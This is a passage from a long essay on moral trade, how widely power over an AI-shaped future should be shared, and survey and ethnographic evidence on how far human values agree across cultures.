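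Such trades do happen. In *Ethics trading*, Kaufman (2015) describes sometimes passing up meat he would otherwise have eaten so that, in exchange, a vegan friend who misses cheese can have some. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Each voted for the other's candidate, so Gore gained votes where they might decide the result and Nader still got votes towards the 5 per cent he needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later held that honest swaps were legal if no money changed hands. In 2012 another site planned to offset donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

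Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Kaufman's friend has to believe that Kaufman skipped the meat and that he would have eaten it without the deal. Receipts or deposits can help show whether people kept their promises. Contract law cannot establish what they would have done otherwise, so Ord expects moral trade to work best between friends or over short periods.

Trade may also satisfy people less when morality is involved. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes moral trade as engagement that depends on ideological differences instead of being blocked by them. But Pelc notes that moral preferences, unlike most tastes in goods, are partly about what other people prefer. Someone who buys apples does not mind if the grocer hates them, but a vegetarian whose friend agrees to eat less meat as part of a trade may still be unhappy that her friend sees nothing wrong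 with eating it.

A trade can also make things worse according to people who took no part in it. Ord thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views are trading, since many deals will please outsiders too. That is reasonable when everyone has something to trade, but less so when some people have no power, because the traders can ignore their objections.

### Hedging against a mistaken morality

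Suppose there are ten moral views, one of which is correct, and nobody knows which. If one believer chosen at random rules the world, there is a one in ten chance that everything goes well, and otherwise almost everything of value is lost. If ten believers, one for each view, each control a tenth of the world's resources, a tenth of the possible value is safe. Critics can therefore say that concentrating power in a small random group leaves the expected value the same and only makes the outcome more variable, which matters to someone who dislikes gambling.

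Supporters reply that powerholders can trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, recognisable utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. If trade lets people with the correct view secure half the possible value with a tenth of the resources, sharing power is worth five times as much as the gamble.

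Other bargains involve what Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But similar values can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who each think worshipping their own god is supremely important have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

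In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (August 2025), the philosopher Tyler John makes hedging part of a political proposal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Someone who wants the future to go well might try to give such a system their own values. John objects that more powerful people may prevent this, that it would be coercive, and that if everybody tried it, they would race one another and destroy much of what they all wanted. His next-best option is "deep democracy", in which the system serves a process that responds to every person's values in full.

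Sharing power in this way is more demanding than majority voting. John wants outcomes to depend on how many people care about something and how much they care, so that 51 per cent of voters cannot simply get their way. He thinks everyone's values should have some place in the future, however odd they are. He compares the result to a parliament of moral theories, which protects everyone against a wrong theory taking control. Sharing power also makes it likely that, if a few things are vastly more valuable than everything else, somebody will be there to pursue them.

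It is less clear how such a process would work. John mentions bargaining theory, whose best-known solution was published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950. Nash's method starts from a default, which is what happens if there is no agreement. Each party scores every option by how much better it is than the default. The scores for each option are then multiplied together, and the parties choose the option with the highest product. Each of the three policies on messages to the stars scored zero with one of the three blocs. If no agreement would be just as bad for each bloc as its worst policy, every product is zero and the three policies tie. The blocs would then need to bargain over something else as well. For example, those who want a ban could pay for telescopes that only listen.

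The choice of default can also change the winner. Suppose option A is better than the default by 2 points for one group and 9 for another, while option B is better by 4 and 5. B wins by 20 (4 × 5) to 18 (2 × 9). Now suppose failing to agree would mean a war, which is 100 points worse than the old default for the first group but only 1 point worse for the second. Measured from this new default, the gains are 102 and 10 for A, and 104 and 6 for B, so A wins by 1,020 to 624. The second group gets its preferred option because it has less to fear from a war. Deep democracy would therefore need agreement on a fair default before the bargaining began.

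### How many powerholders are enough?

Forethought uses simple models to estimate how widely power should be shared. The main one has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures devoted to helping others, hold the correct values and want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, care about the Milky Way but not much about anything beyond it.

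The powerholders then hold an auction for space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies but leave distant ones cheap, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. If there are neither bodhisattvas nor rivals, it achieves none.

Let *p* be the share of people who are bodhisattvas and *q* the share who are rivals. The chance that *N* randomly chosen powerholders are all easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ, the same kind of sum that gave the chance of an assembly missing a rare opinion. If they are not all easygoers, bodhisattvas get *p*/(*p* + *q*) of the distant galaxies on average. The expected value is therefore:

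(1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ) × *p*/(*p* + *q*)

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, this comes to about 9 per cent for 1,000 powerholders, 43 per cent for 10,000 and 50 per cent for 100,000. For larger groups it stays at 50 per cent, because extra people add bodhisattvas and rivals at the same rate.

The gain comes entirely from trade. On average, one in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva, however many powerholders there are, so without trade bodhisattvas would control only 0.01 per cent of the resources. The auction lets a few of them acquire most of the universe from people who hardly want it.

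If easygoers are rare, this advantage disappears. If one person in 100 were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the expected value could not exceed 1 per cent, however many people held power. Forethought admits that people might become greedier for resources as they grow richer or after they reflect on their values.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Even rivals may want some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* examines things that many people want for moral reasons but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone, such as relief for poor people far away. Forethought credits the economist Milton Friedman with first identifying the pattern.

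Suppose each of a million people values a dollar spent on the distant poor at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. Acting alone, none of them gives anything. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each person loses $1 and the poor receive $1 million, which is worth $1,000 to that person. In general, if each of *N* people values a dollar spent on a shared good at *m* times a dollar spent on themselves, the agreement is worthwhile for them when *N* is at least 1/*m*.

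Hybrid goods cannot match this when everyone always wants more. If one galaxy owner wants pleasure and another wants freedom, a perfect compromise only doubles what each gets. Forethought guesses that *m* could be anywhere between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, 1,000 powerholders would have reason to fund half of these shared goods, and a million would have reason to fund them all.

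People might still not fund shared goods, because everyone would rather let the others pay. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would solve this through voluntary contracts, but now thinks free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about a shared good, so that they had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent communities with nobody to collect the money.

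The argument also depends on people giving more when their money would achieve more, but some people spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes whatever it achieves. The shared goal has to be worth having too, and Forethought acknowledges that people might agree on something empty or cruel.

Adding people can also encourage narrower deals. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who each value their nation's glory at 0.8 of their favourite private good, and a shared good at 0.11. Together they would fund the shared good, since 10 × 0.11 is more than 1. Forethought says they would all prefer national glory if each had one compatriot, but this doesn't follow from its figures, because each of the 20 would get 2.2 from the shared good and only 1.6 from national glory. A pair might still break away in the hope that the other 18 would keep paying.

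### One destroyer

Adding powerholders also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. Forethought gives the name "destroyer" to someone who would wreck the future if they could, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. In its model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If *d* is the share of people who are destroyers, the expected value becomes:

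((1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ) × *p*/(*p* + *q*)

The first power is the chance that nobody is a destroyer, and the second is the chance that everybody is an easygoer. The table again assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Powerholders | Expected value with no destroyers | Expected value if 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
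| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

A small group probably has no bodhisattva, so adding people risks little. Once the group probably has one, each newcomer brings more risk than benefit. With these figures, the best group size is about 15,000. Forethought guesses that the share of people who are destroyers is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million. Averaging over that range, it finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 and does harm after that.

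Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that anyone could destroy so much alone, because the others would probably see the danger coming and demand guarantees. The harm also depends on what each powerholder can do without the others' consent. A million people who can each release a virus are far more dangerous than a million people who can each cast one vote on whether to release it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it is a stronger reason to limit what individuals can do alone than to limit how many people take part in decisions.

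### What the estimate assumes

From these models, Forethought concludes that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and 1,000,000. It calls this a rough guide and says the result is very sensitive to its guesses. For example, it estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses, for strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right starting intuitions. The lowest guesses (0.1, 10 and 1 per cent) make bodhisattvas one person in a million, and the highest (50, 50 and 100 per cent) make them one in four. If one person in four were a bodhisattva and one in four a rival, five powerholders would give an expected value of 48 per cent, and there would be hardly any reason to add a sixth.

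In the models, powerholders also differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the world's population. Forethought calls this a major limitation, especially for small groups. People who seize power together are likely to be colleagues or allies, so a thousand of them might have values no more varied than those of a few strangers.

The essay also assumes that there is a correct morality, which its author takes to be whatever they would endorse on reflection. Readers can substitute their own values, and anyone whose values are rare will have reason to want power spread widely. But readers will disagree about who the bodhisattvas are. For example, someone who wants space left untouched is a rival in Forethought's model but would be a bodhisattva in a model based on their own values.

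Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number of people sharing power is above the range its models produce, partly because the models ignore fairness and the tendency of power grabs to favour bad people. Even the top of that range is only one person in 8,000. The models show why a dictator or a small clique would be dangerous, but they give no reason to include everyone else, so the case for doing that has to rest on people's right to a say in what happens to them.

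### Threats and extortion

The differences in values that make trade profitable also make it easier to threaten people. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Her threat makes the outcome without a deal worse for him, while she gives up little. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

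Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than happiness or takes fewer resources to produce, so people who carried out threats with even a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the value of the future. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to people with fewer scruples.

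Ord worries about even milder versions of this problem, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it so that vegetarians will pay him to stop. He replies that if such offers did more harm than good, people would stop making them. This reply works when people lose little by refusing, but it helps less against someone who has already committed to carrying out a threat, or who wants to show the next victim that the threats are real.

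States deal with blackmail by making it a crime, and powerholders could agree to do the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether everyone would accept such a law or whether it would last, since those who expected to gain from threats would have reason to resist it. They also say that little has been published on the problem, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. A single ruler would have no powerful opponents to extort, so threats are one way value diversity clearly makes things worse, though how much worse is unknown.

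### Deadlock

People who want different things may also fail to decide anything. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single member of Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. If each party to a deal has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, a deal that needs everyone's agreement succeeds about 90 per cent of the time with ten parties and almost never with 1,000. Forethought accepts that diverse values make conflict and coordination failures more likely, though it does not include deadlock in its models.

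Many moral trades avoid this problem because they involve only two people. Rebecca and Christopher did not need anyone's permission to give to Oxfam. Shared goods and common limits do need a large group, and the usual remedy is to let a majority decide. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority may ban things that it cares little about and a minority values highly, which removes the gains that diversity was supposed to bring. Forethought makes a similar point about taxes, which may make minorities pay for goods they do not value while the goods they do value go unfunded.

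Existing democracies combine these methods. They decide taxes by majority, require more than a majority to change basic rights, and leave most other things to private agreement. This limits the questions on which deadlock can occur, but does not prevent it.

### Values to leave out

John's proposal gives every value some place in the future "no matter what it is". Taken literally, that includes the wish to hurt people. In *Position*, a workshop paper on training AI systems, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that some widely held values should get no place. They would train AI to be competent within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, AI should adapt to local customs and to genuine trade-offs, such as between growth and conservation. It should not help people give bribes, even where bribery is normal. Bribery may be a sensible response to a corrupt state, but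 an AI that helped with it would keep the state corrupt.

They write about what AI should learn rather than who should hold power, but the same question arises for any group that shares power. They anticipate the objection that a floor chosen by experts lacks democratic legitimacy, and answer that a fair process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have voted for discrimination. They respond to the charge that the floor is a product of Western culture by arguing that each part of it can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. The accuracy of a claim can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its results.

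The floor is less effective against some of the other values Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and they do not want AI to endorse that view. But hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and parents can do it without lying to anyone. Although Kazeev and Phan could appeal to evidence that it harms children, they also let the user's goal determine which results count, and some parents may want obedience above all. They define lawfulness as rules that apply predictably to everyone, and a harsh law can meet that definition. To exclude these values, they would need a moral principle, such as a right not to suffer violence, and that principle would not pass their own test.

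Defenders of shared power can restrict what people do with it without excluding anyone. A country can give the vote to someone who hates a minority and still forbid everyone to attack that minority. A ban on torture would similarly remove the worst threats and prevent bargains like the one in Cederborg's example, where 1 per cent of people could win everything by wanting to build a hell for the rest. Some people would lose out under such a ban, so this is not quite deep democracy as John describes it.

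Somebody would still have to write the list of bans and, as Yudkowsky feared, would probably get some of them wrong. A short list would contain fewer mistakes, and later generations could correct those if they were allowed to amend it. But making the list easier to amend also weakens the protection it gives a minority against the people who can amend it.

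## How far people's values agree across the world

The more people already agree about what is wrong, the longer a list of common bans could be. If nearly everyone wants much the same things, humanity has a common will that a small group can try to act on, and an assembly of 105 people will miss little of it. If people want very different things, the case is stronger for moral trade, or for letting communities decide separately, as Nozick and Kukathas proposed. The evidence below concerns what people value now, and their values might still converge or diverge after long reflection.

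### Seven kinds of behaviour in sixty societies

John Locke wrote in 1690 that nearly every moral rule was condemned by some society. David Hume, writing in 1751, thought that people everywhere admired qualities such as courage, justice and friendship. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested these claims against anthropologists' records. They start from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, situations in which everyone involved can gain. From this theory they predict that people in every society will think seven kinds of cooperative behaviour are good.

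The records came from an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of how particular peoples live. Curry and colleagues used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Searches for passages on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two researchers read them all and noted whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled their disagreements.

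| Behaviour | Observations of praise | Societies where readers found praise (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 17 | 9 |

Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed them approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues conclude that Hume, rather than Locke, was right.

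In Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry goes further and says that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The study does not show this, because its categories are broad enough for very different codes to count as the same. Returning injuries includes both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands vengeance and one that demands mercy can both count as valuing reciprocity. Respecting property means not stealing "from your group at least", which does not rule out stealing from other groups. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people. The instructions also made praise easy to find, because they let readers count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as praise.

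Fairness has the least evidence, with only nine of the 60 societies providing any. Nobody found a society that condemned it. The two researchers counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, while the third reader at first also counted ordinary sharing. The calculation used for the chance of an assembly missing a rare opinion also applies here. If 28 per cent of the world's societies condemned fair division, nine societies picked at random would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.72⁹). For property, with evidence from 54 societies, the share that would be missed equally often is below 6 per cent. However, a value may be missing from a society's record only because less was written about that society, as the readers tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs.

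Such databases have other weaknesses. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment in 15 cultures, lists systematic gaps in the data, unrepresentative selections of societies and outdated coding schemes. Ethnographers may also have relied on elders and chiefs, who had good reason to say that people should respect them.

The seven behaviours leave out much of morality. In comments printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points to rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. He says that people outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig are hardly complaining that he is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. Curry and colleagues reply that people treat disgust as a moral matter only when doing so helps with a problem of cooperation,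 such as preventing the spread of disease, but they accept that sexual morality is still poorly understood.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values. It again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. This makes it less likely that the first 60 societies just happened to fit the theory. The two studies aren't independent, though, because Curry worked on both and the word lists came from people who already knew the theory. Counting words is also a cruder way to find out what people approve of than reading the texts carefully.

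### Ten values in a similar order

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people directly about their values, using a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 of them, such as honesty and wealth. People rate each "as a guiding principle" in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz groups most of these values into ten types, including benevolence (concern for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

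Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings of values in three sets of samples. The first set was meant to represent the general population of 13 nations, or of places within them. The other two were about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54.

| Rank | General samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | Benevolence | Benevolence |
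| 2 | Self-direction (tied) | Self-direction | Self-direction |
| 3 | Universalism (tied) | Universalism | Universalism |
| 4 | Security | Security | Achievement |
| 5 | Conformity | Conformity | Security |
| 6 | Achievement | Achievement | Conformity |
| 7 | Hedonism | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| 8 | Stimulation | Tradition | Stimulation |
| 9 | Tradition | Stimulation | Tradition |
| 10 | Power | Power | Power |

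The three orders are nearly the same, and 83 per cent of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the shared pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. People may say that honesty matters more than wealth because it sounds better, but Schwartz and Bardi answer that such ratings are related to behaviour in many countries, including how people vote and which branch of medicine doctors choose.

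A correlation of 0.80 allows more disagreement than one might expect. A nation could share the teachers' order except that it put conformity first and benevolence fifth. For ten ranked items, the rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/990, where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here *S* is 4² + 4², or 32, so the correlation is 0.81. A nation whose people valued obeying social rules above helping their friends would therefore still count as similar. Schwartz and Bardi themselves say that groups vary substantially around the shared pattern.

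Some of the general samples were also narrow. China's was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, the Netherlands' was employed men, and South Africa's was employed white people in a single town. *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill* uses a larger collection of Schwartz's data, covering 67,145 people in 68 countries, and says that those samples came from people who were convenient to reach. Farmers who never finished school make up a large part of humanity but are largely missing from this research.

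Even if everyone ranked their values in the same order, they could still want different outcomes. Francis I of France supposedly joked that he and the Emperor Charles V agreed completely, since both wanted Milan. Benevolence comes first in all three columns, but it means caring for one's own friends and family. Two parents who put their own children first are rivals if there is only one university place. The same problem arises with helping family and helping one's group, two of Curry's seven behaviours. A group deciding for humanity can't simply act on values like these, because they lead each person to favour different people.

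### Answers that have moved apart

The World Values Survey, the longest record of how values have changed, has questioned adults in more than 100 countries since 1981. By 2022, 76 of those countries had taken part more than once. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds, and countries' average answers to 27 of them became more spread out over the period.

The biggest changes were on questions of personal freedom: homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and whether children should learn obedience. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality can be justified. When first surveyed, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

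Countries moving in opposite directions account for only part of the growing divergence in values. On the questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while those in Asia and Africa hardly changed. In some cases, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. On a scale where 0 means that homosexuality is never justifiable and 1 that it always is, Canada's average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, and Hong Kong's from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew by half. We cannot tell from such figures whether Hong Kong is following Canada with a delay or moving towards a different outcome. All of these findings are therefore compatible with values eventually converging.

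Growing wealth does not seem to produce the same values everywhere. Canada and Hong Kong, for example, had similar incomes per person throughout those two decades. Values have become more alike among neighboring countries even as they have diverged worldwide, and countries with similar religions tend to have similar values. This pattern fits the idea of several regional moralities better than the idea of a single modern one.

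The trend may also have ended. Most of the increase came in the earlier rounds. In the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change after that. The 40 questions cover only a small part of what people value, so a different set might show a different trend. Surveys tend not to ask questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, such as whether it is acceptable to poison a village well.

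National averages also don't show how much people within a country disagree. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found in 2011 that people's value ratings varied much more within countries than between them. Letting each nation decide for itself would therefore leave most moral conflict unresolved, because it would remain within countries.

### Whom should the car hit?

Questions about particular choices are less vague than questions about words like "benevolence". The Moral Machine website shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks whom the car should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

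Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern (including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (largely Latin America, with France and some countries it had influenced). The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the others. The Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving people over pets. The clusters mostly differed in how strongly people held a preference, and seldom in what they preferred. A carmaker would still need to know the strength of these preferences to decide, for example, whether one child should count for more than two pensioners.

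The visitors were volunteers with internet access, and those who gave their details were mostly young, educated men. The game also forced them to favour some kinds of people over others. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed that when people could choose to have the car ignore age, sex and status, most did. The clusters therefore describe how people choose between kinds of victim when they have to, and many people may share a principle of equal treatment that the website gave them no way to express.

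In 2020 Awad and colleagues also published a study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, using older dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In every country, more people approved of diverting the trolley so that it killed one person instead of five than of pushing someone into its path to save the five. On average, about four-fifths approved of diverting the trolley and about half approved of pushing someone. But approval rates differed a good deal between countries, so a law that matched most people's judgement in one country could offend most people in another.

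The options people are given can hide disagreement as well as exaggerate it. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues reported a survey that asked 15,000 people in five countries which answers they would like from an AI system. People's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 AI models. Developers often learn what users want by asking them to choose between answers from such models. If all the answers reflect similar values, developers cannot learn from the choices that some users wanted something else.

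### The same list in a different order

The evidence for agreement and for difference conflicts less than it seems to. Curry and colleagues asked whether each of seven values was present, but did not measure how strongly people held it or what they did when it clashed with another. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently, with some seeming to put family before the group and others the group before family. Their records also contained 18 further cases of conflict between two of the seven values, half of them between family and group. Ethnographers recorded praise for respecting superiors all over the world, yet Australians and Pakistanis now disagree sharply about how much obedience matters in a child.

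Schwartz draws a related distinction between the structure of values and their hierarchy, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains. The structure is how values relate to one another, and the hierarchy is how important each one is to a person or group. He arranges values in a circle, where acting on one tends to serve its neighbours and hinder those on the opposite side. His central claim is that people everywhere share this structure. If he is right, they face the same conflicts between values but may resolve them differently.

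The philosopher David Wong, in his comment on the study by Curry and colleagues, contrasts Confucius with Xunzi, a later Confucian. Both cared about loyalty to parents and about justice. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi held that a son should do what is right rather than follow his father when the two conflict.

Suppose two societies are deciding whether courts may force people to testify against their parents. They agree on what each law would do. Excusing relatives scores 8 out of 10 for loyalty and 3 for fairness to victims, while making them testify scores 3 and 8. The first society gives loyalty a weight of 9 and fairness a weight of 8. Excusing relatives then totals 8 × 9 + 3 × 8, or 96 points, and making them testify totals 3 × 9 + 8 × 8, or 91. The second society gives loyalty a weight of 8 and fairness a weight of 9, which reverses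 the totals, so it makes relatives testify.

Two societies can both prize loyalty and fairness but disagree about which comes first. An ethnographer would record that they share both values. If these were the top two values on a list of ten, and the societies agreed about the other eight, their rankings would have a correlation of 0.99, but they would still have opposite laws when the two values conflict. Real laws differ in this way too. Since 2013, Chinese criminal courts have been unable to compel a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses, while American federal courts protect spouses but have mostly refused to protect parents and children.

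The two societies would agree whenever one option was better for both values. Neither would want a law that let criminals bribe witnesses, because it would be unfair to victims and would tempt people to betray their relatives. So a shared list of values can be enough to rule out some policies for everyone, often the worst ones, but it is not enough to choose among the rest. Most long-running arguments are about those remaining choices, since a policy that goes against everyone's values seldom has many defenders.

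### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The closest thing to a practical test came after the Second World War, when the United Nations tried to write down rights that belong to every human being. In 1947 UNESCO, its agency for education and culture, sent scholars and public figures a questionnaire about the basis for such rights. Several dozen replied, including Gandhi and Aldous Huxley, and a committee concluded that a common list was possible despite their different philosophies. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, described the surprise that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on the rights. Those people said they agreed, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

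The survey was weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than its reputation suggests. Mark Goodale, an anthropologist who published the surviving replies in 2018, found that most came from Europe and North America and that the UN commission responsible for the declaration made little use of them.

The commission nevertheless worked much as Maritain described. An early draft said that nature had given people reason and conscience, and Brazil proposed adding that God had created them in his image. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued against putting such beliefs into a document for everyone. The final text says that human beings have reason and conscience, without saying where they got them.

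The American Anthropological Association objected to the whole project. Its 1947 statement, which Curry and colleagues quote, warned that what one society considers a human right "may be regarded as anti-social by another people". It asked how the declaration could avoid being a list of Western values. (In 1999 the association adopted a new statement in support of human rights.)

Curry's results answer only part of this objection. They suggest that some values are very widespread, including loyalty to the group and respect for superiors. But many human rights protect individuals against their groups and superiors, so someone could accept all seven values and still reject the freedom to change one's religion. Saudi Arabia's delegate rejected that freedom and opposed the article on equal rights in marriage. Pakistan's foreign minister, also a Muslim, defended the right to change religion, so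 the dispute did not simply divide Islam from the West.

On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained: Saudi Arabia; South Africa, which was introducing apartheid; and six communist states, which wanted the Declaration to say more about fascism and the powers of the state.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed by 48 votes to none in 1948, but the voters were governments. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule, so European governments voted while the people they ruled had no delegates. Later endorsements partly made up for this. In 1993, representatives of 171 states reaffirmed the Declaration by consensus at a conference in Vienna. Many of those governments were violating it at the time, so their support shows that they found it hard to reject in public, but it is weaker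 evidence of what they valued.

The Declaration also does not say which right gives way when two conflict. Article 29 lets laws limit rights to protect other people's rights and to meet the just requirements of "morality, public order and the general welfare", and governments disagree about what those require. When the UN turned the Declaration into binding law, it had to split the rights between two treaties, one for civil and political rights and one for economic and social rights, and did not finish them until 1966. The United States has never ratified the economic treaty and China has never ratified the political one, although both countries accept the Declaration, which contains both kinds of right.

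This result is mixed for those who want a small group to act on humanity's common will. The delegates, who would never have agreed on a philosophy, agreed on something close to the short list of limits that shared power would need. But they could do so only by leaving the hard cases open, so whoever interprets the list still has to choose between values.

### What better evidence would look like

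Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from surveys that ask people how important each value is, because people can call every value important. Researchers could instead ask people to choose between pairs of laws that differ in how well they protect families, victims and public safety, and work out from the choices how much of one value people would give up for another. To describe humanity, they would have to interview people with little schooling and no internet access in person, and include answers such as "treat everyone alike" or "leave it to each family".

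It would also help to question the same people for decades. The World Values Survey interviews new people in each round, so it can show that Hong Kong's average has moved but not who changed their mind, or whether the young simply replaced the old. If countries that now lag behind Canada reached the same position and stopped there, that would be real evidence of convergence. If their answers levelled off somewhere else, it would count against it. Giving some of those people more information, and comparing them with others who did not get it, could show whether better-informed people from different countries agree more. (What happens when they also talk to one another is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

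The most useful survey questions would be about choices that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether Earth answers a message from extraterrestrials. Disagreement between Australia and Pakistan about divorce does not prevent a common decision on something else, because each country can keep its own divorce laws. The British poll on answering extraterrestrials is a rare attempt to ask about a choice that everyone must share, but it covered only one country, with less than 1 per cent of the world's people.

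## How discussion and echo chambers change what groups decide

Several of the proposals so far assume that people judge better after talking to one another. Citizens' assemblies deliberate before they vote. Ord's long reflection would be a debate that might last centuries, and Yudkowsky's AI would try to predict what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Landemore relies on discussion to filter out bad ideas. All of these proposals would need to change if discussion mostly makes people copy one another or drives them apart. Experiments have found both effects, but they have also found that discussion can improve judgment. The result depends largely on who takes part and whom they trust.

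### Missing voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes between two terms that people often use interchangeably. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. People who get their news from Facebook friends, for example, may miss other views because they chose friends they liked, and people tend to like those who resemble them. Nguyen imagines a network of only intelligent, reliable aesthetics professors, who would keep him informed about opera but might never tell him that his country was sliding into fascism. People in bubbles also become too confident, because they keep hearing their own opinions repeated. If someone picks advisers who already believe in the Paleo diet for that reason, the advisers' praise of the diet is hardly evidence for it.

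An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders and to trust insiders very highly. Members must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders. Nguyen draws on a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. Limbaugh's consistent attacks on the mainstream media gave his followers a reason to dismiss whatever it reported. Nguyen believes he has also seen echo chambers form around exercise programmes, liberal activism and some academic fields.

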